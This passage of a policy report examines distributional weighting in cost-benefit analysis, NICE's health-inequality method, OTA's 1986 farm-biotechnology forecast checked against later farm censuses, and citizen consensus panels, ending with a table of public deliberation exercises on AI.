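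Economists who oppose weights make a serious argument that regulation is a wasteful way to help poor people. With ε at 1.4, a rule that cost a median household $4 and saved $1 for a household with a third of that income would pass the weighted test. Both households would be better off if the first simply gave the second $2. Supporters of weights can reply that an agency that writes safety rules usually has no power to transfer the $2. This reply is weaker in a parliament, since legislators can raise taxes and pay benefits. An assessment for a parliament should probably include a cash payment among its policy options, like the payment to the insurer's clerks.

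Whether agencies can manage the work is also disputed. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that the method is feasible for many federal agencies, while *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) addresses the modelling and data problems in the 2023 guidance.

### Distribution in British health decisions

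Health technology assessment evaluates drugs, devices and procedures for health systems. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. *Aggregate Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Health Technologies*, by Love-Koh, Cookson and colleagues, examined treatments that NICE had recommended between 2012 and 2014. At the time of the study, no agency of this kind consistently measured the effect on health inequality.

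Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how a treatment's health gains and losses fall across groups. NICE's *Support document* (May 2025) sets out the method. The analyst normally divides the population into fifths by how deprived their local area is, and estimates how many QALYs each fifth gains from the treatment. The analyst then subtracts the QALYs each fifth loses because paying for the treatment leaves the health service less money for other care.

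No one knows exactly who loses care when a health service pays for a new drug. NICE asks analysts to assume first that each fifth of the population, grouped by deprivation, bears 20% of the loss, and then to try two other splits. The steeper of these assigns 24% of the loss to the most deprived fifth and 16% to the least deprived. Suppose a new drug brings 120 QALYs, equally divided, and its cost displaces 100 QALYs of other care. With an equal split of the loss, every fifth gains 4 QALYs. With the steeper split, the most deprived fifth gains nothing and the least deprived gains 8, so the drug widens the gap between them.

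One weakness of the method is how it handles adoption. NICE requires analysts to assume that all groups take up a treatment equally unless they have evidence otherwise, while OMB asked agencies to consider whether take-up varied. NICE's rule probably stops companies from choosing figures that favor their product. But if poorer patients see specialists later than others, and nobody has measured the delay, the analysis will overstate what they gain.

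NICE does not let analysts count a QALY for more because of the patient's social position, or use formulas that express a public preference for reducing inequality. This conflicts less with the American approach than it seems to. OMB weighted dollars by income because a dollar does more for a poorer person, which is not obviously true of a year of healthy life. OMB also told agencies to value a reduction in the risk of death equally for rich and poor, and not to apply income weights to that value.

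According to NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its board that July, its committees had considered only two company submissions using this method since May 2025. One was for pembrolizumab in cervical cancer. The committee criticised the analysis for its overly broad patient group and untested assumptions, but accepted that the drug could reduce inequality and that this could affect how much the health service should be willing to pay. The other was for a biliary tract cancer drug. The committee found that its effect on inequality was negligible, partly because so few patients were eligible.

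NICE expected few companies to use the method, since it intended it for exceptional cases and considers it demanding in data and labour. That is discouraging for frontier AI, which has no equivalent of medicine's records of diagnoses by area or its agreed unit of benefit. Companies also choose whether to submit the analysis, and one whose drug would widen the gap has little reason to do so.

### Judgments in the sum and effects outside it

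Every total has weights, as OMB said in response to the standard objection that weights are value judgments analysts have no business making. Adding up plain dollars counts a dollar as equal in value for everyone, regardless of income, so the plain total is no more neutral than the weighted one. But this doesn't show that 1.4 is the right value. Evidence can help with estimating how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, but it can't settle whether a loss to the poor deserves extra weight beyond that, as some people believe.

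An analyst who can choose ε can also choose the answer. At the insurer, the system is good for the staff when ε is 0.5 and bad for them when it is 0.7, and few legislators would notice the difference in a footnote, which is where OMB put its formula. This is an example of what Jasanoff meant by experts settling political questions out of sight. The best safeguard is to publish the table of groups first, then W for several values of ε, including 0, and the switch point, so that legislators can decide how much a clerk's dollar should count.

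Power and dignity are a more serious difficulty, because they do not fit naturally into d_g. If an analyst asked the adjusters how much they would pay to avoid having the system time their work, the answers would put a lower price on the dignity of the poor, who can afford to pay less. A switch point can help here as well. The plain total of $0.95 million would fall to zero if each of the 700 adjusters thought the monitoring as bad as losing about $1,360 a year. Legislators or the adjusters themselves can judge whether the harm seems larger or smaller than that without having to put a price on dignity.

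This works less well for power, which affects how people will share later gains. If the system makes adjusters easy to replace, they may get their $500 this year but be unable to bargain for anything next year. An analyst should describe that risk beside the table, but any figure for it would depend on guesses about future negotiations.

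## A forecast put to the test: who would gain from farm biotechnology

OTA's forecast about farming can be checked, unlike the $12,000 a year that clerks lose at the invented insurer. In the mid-1980s, OTA told Congress which American farms would gain and which would disappear by 2000 as genetic engineering and computers spread, and it gave numbers for both. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has since counted the farms.

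The full study is the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) *Technology, Public Policy, and the Changing Structure of American Agriculture* (1986). Five congressional committees asked for it, and OTA's Board approved it in July 1983. Family farmers were better represented than most groups likely to lose from a new technology, since two of the subcommittees behind the request, one in each house, had family farms in their names. The committees complained that they knew too little about how new technology and farm policy would interact. In March 1985 OTA sent them an interim report of the same title (1985), because Congress was about to rewrite the main farm law.

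The 19 members of the advisory panel agreed on little. They included an executive from Monsanto, which was developing a growth hormone for dairy cows, and the chairman of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred. There were also three farmers, a rural sociologist from Cornell University and a director from the Environmental Policy Institute. The Monsanto executive seems to have resigned in May 1985, two months after the interim report.

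### From 300 scientists to a count of farms

OTA began by sending a three-round questionnaire to about 300 scientists and research administrators in the public and private sectors. It used their answers and later interviews to identify 28 areas of technology with at least an even chance of emerging before 2000. These areas contained about 150 technologies. Some were already in use, such as electronic tags that let a machine feed each cow its own ration. Others were still in the laboratory, such as crops that would supply their own fertiliser.

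OTA then estimated the technologies' effect on yields and total output under different assumptions, including one of no new technology. The milk forecast shows the method at its best. OTA expected American cows to produce 126 billion pounds of milk in 2000 without new technology and 192 billion in the most likely case, so readers could see how much output it attributed to new technology.

To find out who would benefit, OTA sorted farms into five classes by annual sales, in 1982 dollars.

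| Class and annual sales | Farms in 1982 | Share of farms | Share of net farm income | Forecast for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, under $20,000 | 1,355,300 | 60.5% | −3.8% | 637,600 |
| Part-time, $20,000 to $99,999 | 581,600 | 26.0% | 5.4% | 362,600 |
| Moderate, $100,000 to $199,999 | 180,700 | 8.1% | 14.6% | 75,000 |
| Large, $200,000 to $499,999 | 93,900 | 4.2% | 20.4% | 125,000 |
| Very large, $500,000 or more | 27,800 | 1.2% | 63.5% | 50,000 |
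| All farms | 2,239,300 | 100% | 100% | 1,250,200 |

The shares of farms are calculated from OTA's counts. OTA's summary table lists moderate farms as 10% of the total in 1982, which does not match those counts.

The forecasts in the last column came from a Markov chain. This method uses the rates at which farms moved from one class to another, or closed, over a past period and assumes those rates will continue. If 5 in every 100 moderate farms grew into the next class every five years and 15 shrank or closed, the same rates are applied to each five-year period until 2000. OTA took its rates from 1969 to 1982. The 150 technologies did not enter the calculation, except insofar as earlier inventions had shaped the trend. OTA forecast milk figures with and without new technology, but did not do the same for farm numbers. So although it expected the country to lose nearly a million farms, it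 never estimated how many of them biotechnology would close.

The number of moderate farms rose by 111% between 1969 and 1982, but OTA expected it to fall by 58% in the next 18 years because these farms were earning much less. After adjusting for inflation, the average moderate farm earned about $63,100 from farming in 1969 and $77,900 in the boom year of 1974, but only $17,800 in 1982. Most families at that level already relied on a second income.

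OTA also simulated individual farms, which brought it closer to tracing the effects on each group. The interim report lists 15 typical crop farms and eight dairies in four states. The crop farms were of five kinds, from corn and soybeans in Illinois to cotton in Texas, with three sizes of each. OTA simulated them all under different farm programmes, tax rules, technologies and levels of debt to see which would survive.

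### The expected winners and losers

OTA expected at least 70% of the largest farms to adopt some of the new technologies, compared with 40% of moderate farms and about 10% of small ones. The gains would go mainly to farms that adopted early, before everyone else's extra output pushed prices down, and most early adopters would be large. OTA thought moderate farms would be at a disadvantage because they would get the technology later or find it harder to reach good markets, not because the research itself favoured big farms.

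Government farm programmes widened the gap because they paid by the unit of output, so the largest producers received the most. In the simulations, large farms survived and prospered without any payments, while moderate farms needed them. Cheaper loans helped farms in debt more than rescheduling their debts did, and tighter tax rules made little difference to survival.

OTA also predicted that dairying would move from the smaller herds of the Great Lakes states and the Northeast to large herds in the Southwest and West, because it showed both the greatest savings from size and the greatest expected gains in yield. Some towns would grow as centres for processing and technical services, while others would decline. OTA found that very large farms in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida were associated with poverty, bad housing and exploitative labour practices. It found no clear evidence that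 changes in farm size had harmed rural communities in the Midwest in the 1970s. It expected consumers everywhere to get cheaper and more reliable food.

The panel's farmers doubted that this was progress. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist at Dartmouth College who sat on the panel, wrote in a newspaper column that an equipment maker had told the panel about a tractor that would sense soil nutrients and mix fertiliser as it went (Meadows, 1986). An Iowa hog farmer answered that only people who already had millions could afford one, and that it would break down on a holiday weekend. Meadows thought that the costs of farm consolidation, if anyone totalled them, would outweigh the benefits. She also wrote that OTA had found the highest poverty in the counties with the biggest farms, but she did not mention that the finding came from one group of states.

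The forecast also became less conditional between the report and the column. The full report says the number of farms would fall to 1.2 million "if present trends continue", while Meadows quotes OTA as concluding that about a million farms "will disappear". A forecast's conditions are easily lost when it includes a number, because people remember the number.

### What the farm censuses found

OTA's least accurate forecast was for the total number of farms, which it expected to fall by 44% in 18 years. USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *2002 Census of Agriculture* counted 2.13 million farms, a fall of 5% in 20 years.

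Some of the gap comes from the way USDA counts farms. A farm is any place that sells $1,000 of produce a year, or normally would, and inflation makes that threshold easier to reach. Iowa State University's *Number of Farms by State* notes two further changes. From 1997, a place that received $1,000 in government payments counted as a farm even if it sold nothing. The 2002 census then introduced a new counting procedure, which makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. USDA first published a total of 1.91 million farms for 1997 and later revised it to 2.22 million under the new procedure. Subtracting the same 300,000 from the 2002 figure still leaves about 1.8 million farms, nearly 600,000 more than OTA expected.

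Off-farm income is the most likely explanation, and OTA's own figures already included it. Small farms lost an average of $625 from farming in 1982, but the families who ran them earned about $20,500 off the farm. OTA took the persistent losses as a sign that these farms would close, though it acknowledged that hobby farms might slow the decline. The USDA Economic Research Service later observed that off-farm jobs had helped people stay on farms that made no profit.

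Comparing moderate farms takes more care, because rising prices can move a farm into a higher sales class even if it grows nothing extra. The USDA Economic Research Service therefore adjusts sales classes by an index of farm prices. That index was almost the same in 2002 as in 1982, so the classes for those two years can be compared directly. The census's middle sales class, $100,000 to $249,999, is slightly wider than OTA's. The number of farms in it fell from about 216,000 in 1982 to about 159,000 in 2002, according to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *2007 Census of Agriculture*, which also reports earlier years. That is a fall of 26%, less than half the rate OTA forecast.

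The adjustment does not show how much buying power farm families lost. Consumer prices rose by more than 80% over the same 20 years. A farm that sold $150,000 of grain in 2002 was about as large as one that sold $150,000 in 1982, but the money bought the family little more than half as much. So the number of moderate farms held up better than OTA feared, but the living they provided probably did not.

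OTA correctly forecast that production would become more concentrated, but it overestimated how fast. Its figures imply that a little over 300,000 farms produced 75% of output in 1982, and it expected about 50,000 to do so by 2000. The trade paper Farm and Dairy reported that it took 144,000 farms in 2002 and 125,000 in 2007. The number had therefore roughly halved in the 20 years to 2002, whereas OTA had forecast a sixfold fall by 2000.

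OTA underestimated how many farms would become very large. It forecast 50,000 farms with sales of $500,000 or more, but by 2002 there were about 70,600, each with a smaller share of the market than it had expected. *Million-Dollar Farms in the New Century* (Hoppe, Korb and Banker, 2008) found that farms with at least $1 million in annual sales, measured in 2002 dollars, increased their share of all sales from about a fourth in 1982 to about half in 2002. Most of these farms were still family businesses, as OTA had found of the large farms of its day.

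| Forecast | 1982 | OTA's figure for 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All farms | 2.24 million | 1.25 million | 2.13 million in 2002, or about 1.8 million by the old count |
| Change in mid-size farms | | −58% | −26% by 2002 |
| Very large farms | 27,800 | 50,000 | 70,600 in 2002 |
| Farms producing 75% of output | just over 300,000 | 50,000 | 144,000 in 2002 |
| Milk per cow, pounds a year | 12,300 | 24,700 | about 18,200 in 2000 |

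OTA's forecast for milk per cow was the one most directly about biotechnology. OTA expected yields to grow by 3.9% a year, well above the 2.6% of the previous two decades. They grew by about 2.2% a year, more slowly than before the new technologies arrived. In May 2026 the average cow gave 2,128 pounds, according to The Farmer's Exchange's *June Cow Numbers, Output Climbs Above 2025 Rates* (2026). At that rate, a cow would give about 25,000 pounds a year, though yields are high in May. American cows have reached the level OTA forecast for 2000 about 25 years late.

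OTA's crop forecasts for 2000 were much more accurate. It forecast 139 bushels of corn an acre, and farmers harvested about 137. It forecast 37 bushels of soybeans and 45 of wheat, and the results were 38 and 42. Yields vary with the weather, so a single harvest is a rough test. OTA had also said that biotechnology would do little for crops before 2000, and its forecasts mostly extended the existing trend. It did expect a break from the trend in milk production, and that forecast was off by thousands of pounds per cow.

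### The cow hormone

Much of the optimism about milk rested on bovine growth hormone, also called bovine somatotropin. A cow's pituitary gland makes the hormone, which stimulates milk production. Genetic engineers put its gene into bacteria, which made the hormone in bulk for farmers to inject. In trials at Cornell, treated cows gave at least 12% more milk on the same feed, according to OTA's interim report. In the full report a year later, OTA put the gain at 20 to 30%, with a modest increase in feed, and expected the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the hormone within three years.

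In Meadows's account of the panel, a biotechnology executive promised that a hormone would raise milk production per cow by 25% before 1990. The farmers asked, "Who needs it?" The government was already spending nearly $3 billion a year on surplus milk. The farmers predicted that the richest farmers would buy the hormone first, to get ahead of the others, and that there would be fewer dairy farmers but no more milk than before.

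OTA returned to the subject in *U.S. Dairy Industry at a Crossroad* (1991) and *A New Technological Era for American Agriculture* (1992). By then it put the average gain at about 12%, depending on how well the farmer managed the herd. It reported that treated cows, like other high-yielding cows, were less likely to become pregnant, and that the composition of their milk stayed within the normal range. OTA had also become more careful in forecasting adoption. It warned that public opposition could keep a technology out of use even after regulators approved it, and acknowledged that few farmers had bought the computers that forecasters once expected on every farm by 1990.

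The FDA approved the hormone in November 1993, more than four years later than OTA had expected in 1986. Monsanto began selling it the following February, after a 90-day delay that Congress had imposed. The hormone never became standard, and a USDA survey in 2007 found that about 15% of dairy farms used it, on about 17% of the country's cows. Large farms were much more likely to use it. About 9% of herds with fewer than 100 cows received it, compared with more than 40% of herds with 500 or more. By then, shops and milk processors had begun to demand milk from untreated cows.

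OTA correctly predicted the order of adoption, and its figure of 10% for small farms was close, although its forecast covered a whole range of technologies and classed farms by sales, not cows. Nothing about the hormone requires a big farm. A dose costs about the same whether the farmer has 50 cows or 5,000, whereas a milking parlour or a large tractor costs less per cow in a larger herd. But a cow that makes more milk needs better feed and closer attention, and large herds were more likely to have specialist staff and detailed records. If that explains the pattern, a technology can favour large users even when they pay the same price as small ones.

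Small dairies did disappear. OTA's figures imply about 165,000 dairy farms in 1982. In 2025 there were 23,600 licensed herds, a somewhat different measure, down 1,000 in a year, and the average herd had grown to 397 cows (St. James, 2026, *Dairy Report Shows More Milk, Fewer Farms Ahead*). *Milk production is up despite decades-long decline in US dairy farms* (Vassallo, 2026) reports that the country has lost an average of more than 2,100 dairy farms a year since 2003, while milk output has risen. That rate and the 2025 count imply about 70,000 herds in 2003. The industry also moved west, as OTA had predicted, and California overtook Wisconsin as the leading dairy state in 1993, before the hormone went on sale.

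The timing makes it hard to blame the hormone for most of this. Farms were closing quickly before 1994, and they kept closing at a similar pace after its use had begun to decline. Congress had also paid about 14,000 farmers to slaughter or export their herds in 1986 and 1987 and stay out of dairying for five years. The farmers on OTA's panel were right that there would be fewer dairy farmers, but wrong that milk output would not rise and probably wrong about the main cause. OTA had already found in 1986 that large dairies had lower costs with or without the injections.

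### What Congress did with the options

OTA set out separate policies for each size of farm, in case Congress wanted to keep farms of all sizes in business. Farms with more than $250,000 in sales would lose direct payments and most government credit, because the simulations showed that they could manage without this support. Moderate-sized farms would keep income support and get help in adopting new technology. Those farmers who still could not compete would get retraining, with financial help modelled on the scheme that sent American soldiers to college after the Second World War. OTA said that farm subsidies had done little for the poorest subsistence farmers and could do little, and it recommended social programmes for them.

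Congress had OTA's interim report, but not the full one, when it passed its farm law in December 1985. The law gave the Extension Service, which advises farmers, explicit authority to test and evaluate new products. OTA wanted more of this work because independent tests would save farmers with moderate-size farms the cost of experimenting. We can't tell from the sequence of events alone whether Congress acted because of OTA.

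On the larger question, Congress did the opposite and continued to pay farms of every size, subject to a limit per person that large operators could often get around by dividing their businesses. OTA had suggested loans that in effect guaranteed a minimum price, but only for moderate farms. Congress introduced such loans for cotton and rice and opened them to large growers as well. It did not add an income test for payments until 2002, and that test excluded people with incomes above $2.5 million a year unless they earned most of it from farming.

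Meadows thought ending subsidies to the largest farms was among the report's most useful suggestions. By her account, more than half of federal farm subsidies went to the largest 1.2% of farms. It was also the suggestion that would have taken money from an organised group. OTA's evidence on who gained was good enough to support the proposal, but the evidence made little difference.

Kuchler and Offutt (1986) reviewed the study in the *American Journal of Agricultural Economics* within months of its publication. Susan Offutt later advised OTA on its 1992 report, and from 1996 she ran the Economic Research Service, which produced much of the evidence on how American farms had changed since OTA's forecast.

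### How far to trust such a forecast

Congress could have relied on OTA for the direction of change and for the order in which groups would gain or lose. As OTA predicted, large farms gained on moderate ones, dairying moved west and bigger herds adopted the hormone first. The forecast would have been a sound basis for policies that needed only direction and order, such as moving subsidies away from the largest farms or preparing dairy regions for closures.

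A policy that depended on OTA's numbers would have worked poorly. If Congress had set up a retraining programme for all 989,000 farms that OTA expected to disappear, it would probably have been far too big. The net loss by 2002 was about 110,000 farms on the published counts, or about 400,000 after allowing for the new counting procedure. The real need was larger than either figure, because net figures leave out families who quit and sold to newcomers. But most of the people on small farms whom the programme aimed to help already had other jobs.

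OTA's crop forecasts also followed a trend and were accurate, so the trend-following method alone does not explain these errors. The farm forecast relied on a 13-year trend that included an extraordinary boom and the start of a slump, which made it a poor guide to the next 18 years. For milk, the expert advice was the more likely cause. Scientists who work on a technology know best what it can do in a trial, but they have less reason to know how long a regulator will take or whether shoppers will object. A panel that included farmers heard doubts on both points, but OTA still put the forecast of 24,700 pounds in its report.

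The study would have been more useful if it had published a range, with the most important assumption stated beside it, and set early checkpoints. Both practices would also suit a forecast about AI. OTA did give a figure of 1.8 million farms for 1990, and its path implied about 1.7 million in 1992. The 1992 census counted 1.93 million. Comparing the two 1992 figures would have shown, eight years before the forecast fell due, that farms were disappearing much more slowly than expected.

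## What panels of ordinary citizens add

In 1987, Denmark's parliamentary technology office, the Danish Board of Technology, put gene technology in industry and agriculture before a panel of ordinary citizens. It looked for people with no special knowledge of the subject or stake in it, and let them write the report. OTA, which had published its full forecast for American farms the year before, had heard doubts from the farmers on its own panel, but it had invited them as an affected group. The Danish office called its event a consensus conference. The Board had held 24 by 2005, on subjects that included telecommuting and the future of fishing, and has since lost its public funding.

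The idea of citizens' panels came from an American method for experts, as Guston recounts in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (1998). In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health began gathering medical specialists to agree on disputed questions, starting with breast cancer screening. The Danes borrowed the format but had lay people make the judgments.

### How a consensus conference works

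The office first chose a topic that people disagreed about and that parliament would soon have to deal with. Sclove reports that the best topics were broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. The office then appointed a steering committee to oversee the event. A typical committee had an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and a project manager from the office's staff.

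To find the panel, the office advertised in newspapers or wrote to 2,000 people chosen at random. Anyone interested sent back a page about themselves and their reasons for wanting to take part. The office usually received 100 to 200 replies and picked about 15 people who roughly reflected the population. Panels included homemakers, factory workers and garbage collectors as well as graduates.

The panel met for two preparatory weekends. At the first, with a neutral facilitator, members discussed a background paper that the steering committee had checked, and began drafting questions. The office then looked for experts who could answer them, including people from unions, companies and environmental groups. At the second weekend the panel did more reading and refined its questions, and the experts prepared answers in plain language.

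The public forum lasted four days and took place in the parliament building. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day, the panel cross-examined the experts together so that members could compare their answers. The experts then left, and the panel spent the rest of that day and the next writing its report, which usually ran to 15 to 30 pages. On the last day, the experts could correct factual errors but could not comment on the substance. The panel then presented the report to the press. OTA's panels, by contrast, only advised the staff who wrote its reports.

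### The Danish record

In November 1992, a citizen panel on genetically engineered animals feared that patents on animals would encourage people to treat them purely as objects, and that people might one day be treated the same way. The panel warned that altered animals released into the wild could displace other species or pass on unwanted traits. But it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in fenced fields, and it supported freezing animal sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity. Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, wrote that such panels did as good a job as an ethicist could and also had "large political credibility", though he directed the Danish office and was praising his own institution's method.

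The panel raised ownership as a question about the moral standing of animals. Sclove's summary of the report mentions no concern about who would earn the royalties or whether small farmers could afford the animals.

The strongest claims about the influence of Danish panels concern those held in the late 1980s. Sclove credits them with leading the Danish parliament to limit the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, keep genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and prohibit the irradiation of all foods except dry spices. The decision on genetically modified animals followed a 1987 panel, and the irradiation policy followed one in 1989.

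Sclove campaigned for such panels in the United States, but others also found that they had an effect. Joss surveyed and interviewed Danish members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), and Guston cites this work in saying that the 1989 panel on the human genome led to a law. According to Sclove, several members took conference reports down from their office shelves during the interviews. By 1995, about 35% of Danes had heard of the conferences.

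None of this shows what parliament would have done without the panels. A parliament willing to host them was probably already cautious about genetics, and it could have passed the same laws on the advice of its own committees. Sclove also cites a 1991 European Commission study in which Danes were more likely than people elsewhere to understand and support their country's biotechnology policy. By then the Danish office was paying for hundreds of local debates on biotechnology, so it's hard to say how much the panels contributed.

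### What lay panels notice

Two reports on the human genome, one by OTA in 1988 and the other by a Danish panel in 1989, allow a more direct comparison between experts and lay people. OTA's summary said "the core issue" was how to divide money between genome research and other biomedical work. The Danish panel opened with social concerns. It recalled the eugenics programmes of the 1930s and feared that parents would come to expect perfect children. Fourteen of its 15 members wanted a law against screening fetuses for conditions such as colour blindness in most circumstances. OTA's chapter on ethics took up 11 of the report's 218 pages, and none of its substance reached the summary, which was generally the only part that members of Congress or their staff read.

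Sclove, who made the comparison, acknowledges that it involves his own judgment and that OTA gave far more technical detail. He also compared two American reports from 2006 on biomonitoring, the measurement of industrial chemicals in people's bodies. One was by a National Research Council committee and the other by a lay panel in Boston. Both dealt with ethics. The experts noted that poor people and minorities might be more exposed to chemicals, but they generally paid little attention to unequal power. The lay panel wanted a law to stop employers and insurers from seeing anyone's results without written consent, and it did not want industry to dominate the oversight boards.

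In May 2003, a Danish citizen panel questioned economists about environmental economics, in which analysts put a price on things such as clean water. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, found that the panel forced the economists to defend value judgments they shared as a profession. In Blok's view, they defended them badly because they had not thought about their own values. Jasanoff wanted this kind of hearing for distributional questions. At such a hearing, an economist who counts a dollar equally no matter who receives it would have to explain that choice to a panel member such as a cashier.

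But lay people can only follow up on what they have heard about. At a 1995 Danish conference on gene therapy, experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments, which was the practice in Denmark. Under European law, nobody can patent a method of treating a patient, but companies can patent the drugs it uses. A panel that took the experts' answer at face value might have thought that nobody could own the benefits of gene therapy.

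### The first American panel

Organisers in Boston tried the Danish method in April 1997 with a panel on telecommunications and the future of democracy, which cost about $64,000. Students telephoned about 1,000 random numbers and found 125 possible members, but they needed posters and community groups to reach a mix of races, ages and levels of education. Nine of the 15 panellists came from the telephone calls and six from the extra recruiting. Six of the 15 had never used the internet. Each panellist received $100 a day for seven days' work.

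Of the sixteen experts who spoke, seven came from companies, four from universities, three from government and two from non-profit organisations. In its four-page statement, the panel called for online privacy protection and community involvement in telecommunications policy. It also wanted high-tech companies to return a percentage of their earnings to communities and non-profit groups. The panel made this demand about distribution even though nearly half the speakers came from companies. A *Boston Globe* reporter thought the recommendations leaned "noticeably to the left".

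Guston, who watched the public sessions, had students interview 37 people several months later, including 14 of the 15 panellists. He looked for effects on official decisions, on policymakers' thinking, on what the experts and organisers learned, and on what the lay members and the wider public learned. The interviewees agreed most strongly that the panel had changed no law, budget or regulation. Its only formal links with the federal government were an aide to a local congressman and an official who liaised with Congress. Congress had passed a major telecommunications act the year before, and the panellists chose not to address the decisions still pending.

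The members themselves gained more. Nine of the 14 said they had learned something about telecommunications, and all 14 said they would very likely serve again. But only four felt better able to influence public policy, and five were dissatisfied with the report, which one of them said the panel had rushed. Some said such panels could rebuild trust in government if the government acted on them. Guston concluded that continuing to hold panels without trying to give them influence would be "a cruel hoax" on the participants.

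Sclove, who helped steer the project and was one of its expert witnesses, openly described its faults in PLA Notes (2001). On computers in schools, the panel heard three similar, enthusiastic talks and no critic, then backed wiring every school. A member of the steering committee who had listened to the same sessions told Guston's students that there was no evidence computers improved learning. The experts were also unpaid, and most would not stay for the second day, so the panel never cross-examined them together.

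### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government sponsored a much larger exercise on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It ran alongside official reviews of the science and the economics. The official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, record that the government promised to take lay views into account. Members of the public helped to frame the questions. In November 2002, before anyone wrote the materials, the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people to find out how they thought about GM crops. Eight of the workshops were with citizens who had taken no active part in the controversy.

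The debate, called GM Nation?, lasted six weeks in June and July 2003. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe its three parts. The public meetings were open to anyone, included six national events and more than 600 local ones, and drew an estimated 20,000 people. A website offered information and a questionnaire, which people could also fill in on paper, and the organisers received 36,553 responses. As a check on the other two parts, 77 people, recruited to reflect the population, met in ten closed groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject on their own, and met again.

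According to the trade publication Fruitnet, 85% of respondents to the questionnaire believed that GM crops would benefit producers and not consumers, and 93% thought that profit drove the technology more than the public interest did. These respondents had chosen to take part, and many had strong opinions. Ipsos' *GM Food*, a national survey conducted immediately afterwards, found that 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither, while 45% agreed that GM crops could bring future benefits for consumers. The two surveys worded the question differently, but they give very different impressions of how far the public had made up its mind.

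The closed groups fell between the two. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that most members began without a fixed position. Over the fortnight they became more convinced of some possible medical benefits and more worried about the risks. They wanted to delay commercial growing, whereas just over half of the people in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. A government that read only the questionnaires would therefore have overestimated outright opposition. If it had read only the survey, it might have missed that people grew more cautious as they learned more.

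Rowe and colleagues found that participants enjoyed the national meetings and thought them fairly run. But the participants were not representative of the public, they had too little time, and the debate had only a minor influence on policy. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle and refused GM beet and oilseed rape, based largely on field trials that measured the crops' effects on wildlife. The maize's maker withdrew it within weeks.

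Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that advisers to the government called the original budget of £250,000 "derisory" and warned that the public might see the debate as a public relations exercise. The final budget was £500,000. Splitting the work into three strands may have done as much harm as the budget problems. Citizens in one strand said the gains would go to producers, while analysts in another worked out the economic costs and benefits, and neither group had much chance to question the other.

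### Objections and replies

The Boston and British exercises had problems that critics find in lay panels generally. One is that volunteers differ from everyone else. When the Danish office wrote to 2,000 people, at least nine in ten did not reply, and those who did probably cared more about public affairs than their neighbours. The usual remedy is to draw names by lot and then balance the people who accept by age, sex, education and region. Paying members and covering their travel also helps, as some Boston panellists said. These steps cannot bring in people who refuse, but they avoid the worst distortions of an open meeting.

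A small panel can also miss a minority group by chance. If 15 people are drawn purely at random, a group that makes up 5% of the population has a 46% chance of having nobody on the panel. With 60 people, that chance falls to about 5%. A panel on gains and losses should therefore reserve places for groups that may lose, even if this overrepresents them. The Boston organisers accepted a similar imbalance, with African Americans making up four of their 15 panellists but about 6% of the county's population.

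The organisers also have a great deal of power over the result, because they pick the topic, the background paper and the people who choose the experts. A mixed steering committee and questions written by the panel limit this power, and Sclove suggests that a panel should hear at least three very different expert opinions on each disputed issue. Organisers could also run several panels on the same question with different experts. If those panels agreed, the choice of experts would matter less.

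An American exercise in 2008 came close to that design. It brought together 74 people at six sites in six states to discuss using technology to enhance human abilities. They all met online with the same experts, but each site wrote its own conclusions. Five of the six sites put research on treating disease ahead of research on enhancement. The share of participants who expected the benefits of enhancement to exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%. Sclove estimates that the exercise cost roughly $500,000.

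Seeking consensus may also lead members with a minority view to give way to the group. *The Danish consensus conference*, a critical evaluation of the model, describes agreement as coming from deliberation, not from voting or bargaining. That sounds attractive when a panel is discussing animal welfare, but less so when a technology would benefit 12 members and put three out of work. Consensus is still a common expectation. For *Parliamentarians perspectives on deliberative democracy* (2026), Carnegie UK surveyed politicians using a description of such methods that included the aim of "reaching a consensus view that influences decision-making processes".

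The Danish reports often listed points on which members could not agree. A Dutch panel's 1993 report on animal biotechnology had separate majority and minority opinions, and the organisers decided to call the event a public debate instead. When the question is who gains and who loses, a panel should also report who disagreed. If a panel votes eleven to four in favour, a legislator learns much more from the result if the report adds that all four opponents were clerks.

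Finally, decision makers can ignore a panel. To some extent they should be able to, because nobody elected its members, and Joss concluded that participation should assist decisions, not replace them. But a government can be required to respond. Some British local authorities that commission citizens' juries, which are similar to consensus conferences, have agreed by contract to respond to them formally. Sclove adds that a public body should not make its decision just before the panel reports.

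### Panels on AI

Since 2023 governments, companies and a non-profit organisation have put questions about AI to the public in several different ways.

| Exercise | Who convened it | Who took part | What they considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for a chatbot, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit | About 1,000 Americans, online | Which principles a chatbot should follow |
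| Community forum, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford University | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave towards users |
| Citizens' panel, 2024 | Belgian government | 60 people drawn by lot | What citizens expect from AI in the European Union |
| Online assembly, 2024 | Taiwan's digital ministry | About 450 people, invited by random text message | How to deal with scams and false information online |
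| Global Dialogues, from 2024 | Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 people a round, in more than 60 countries | Trust in AI, and its expected effects on daily life |
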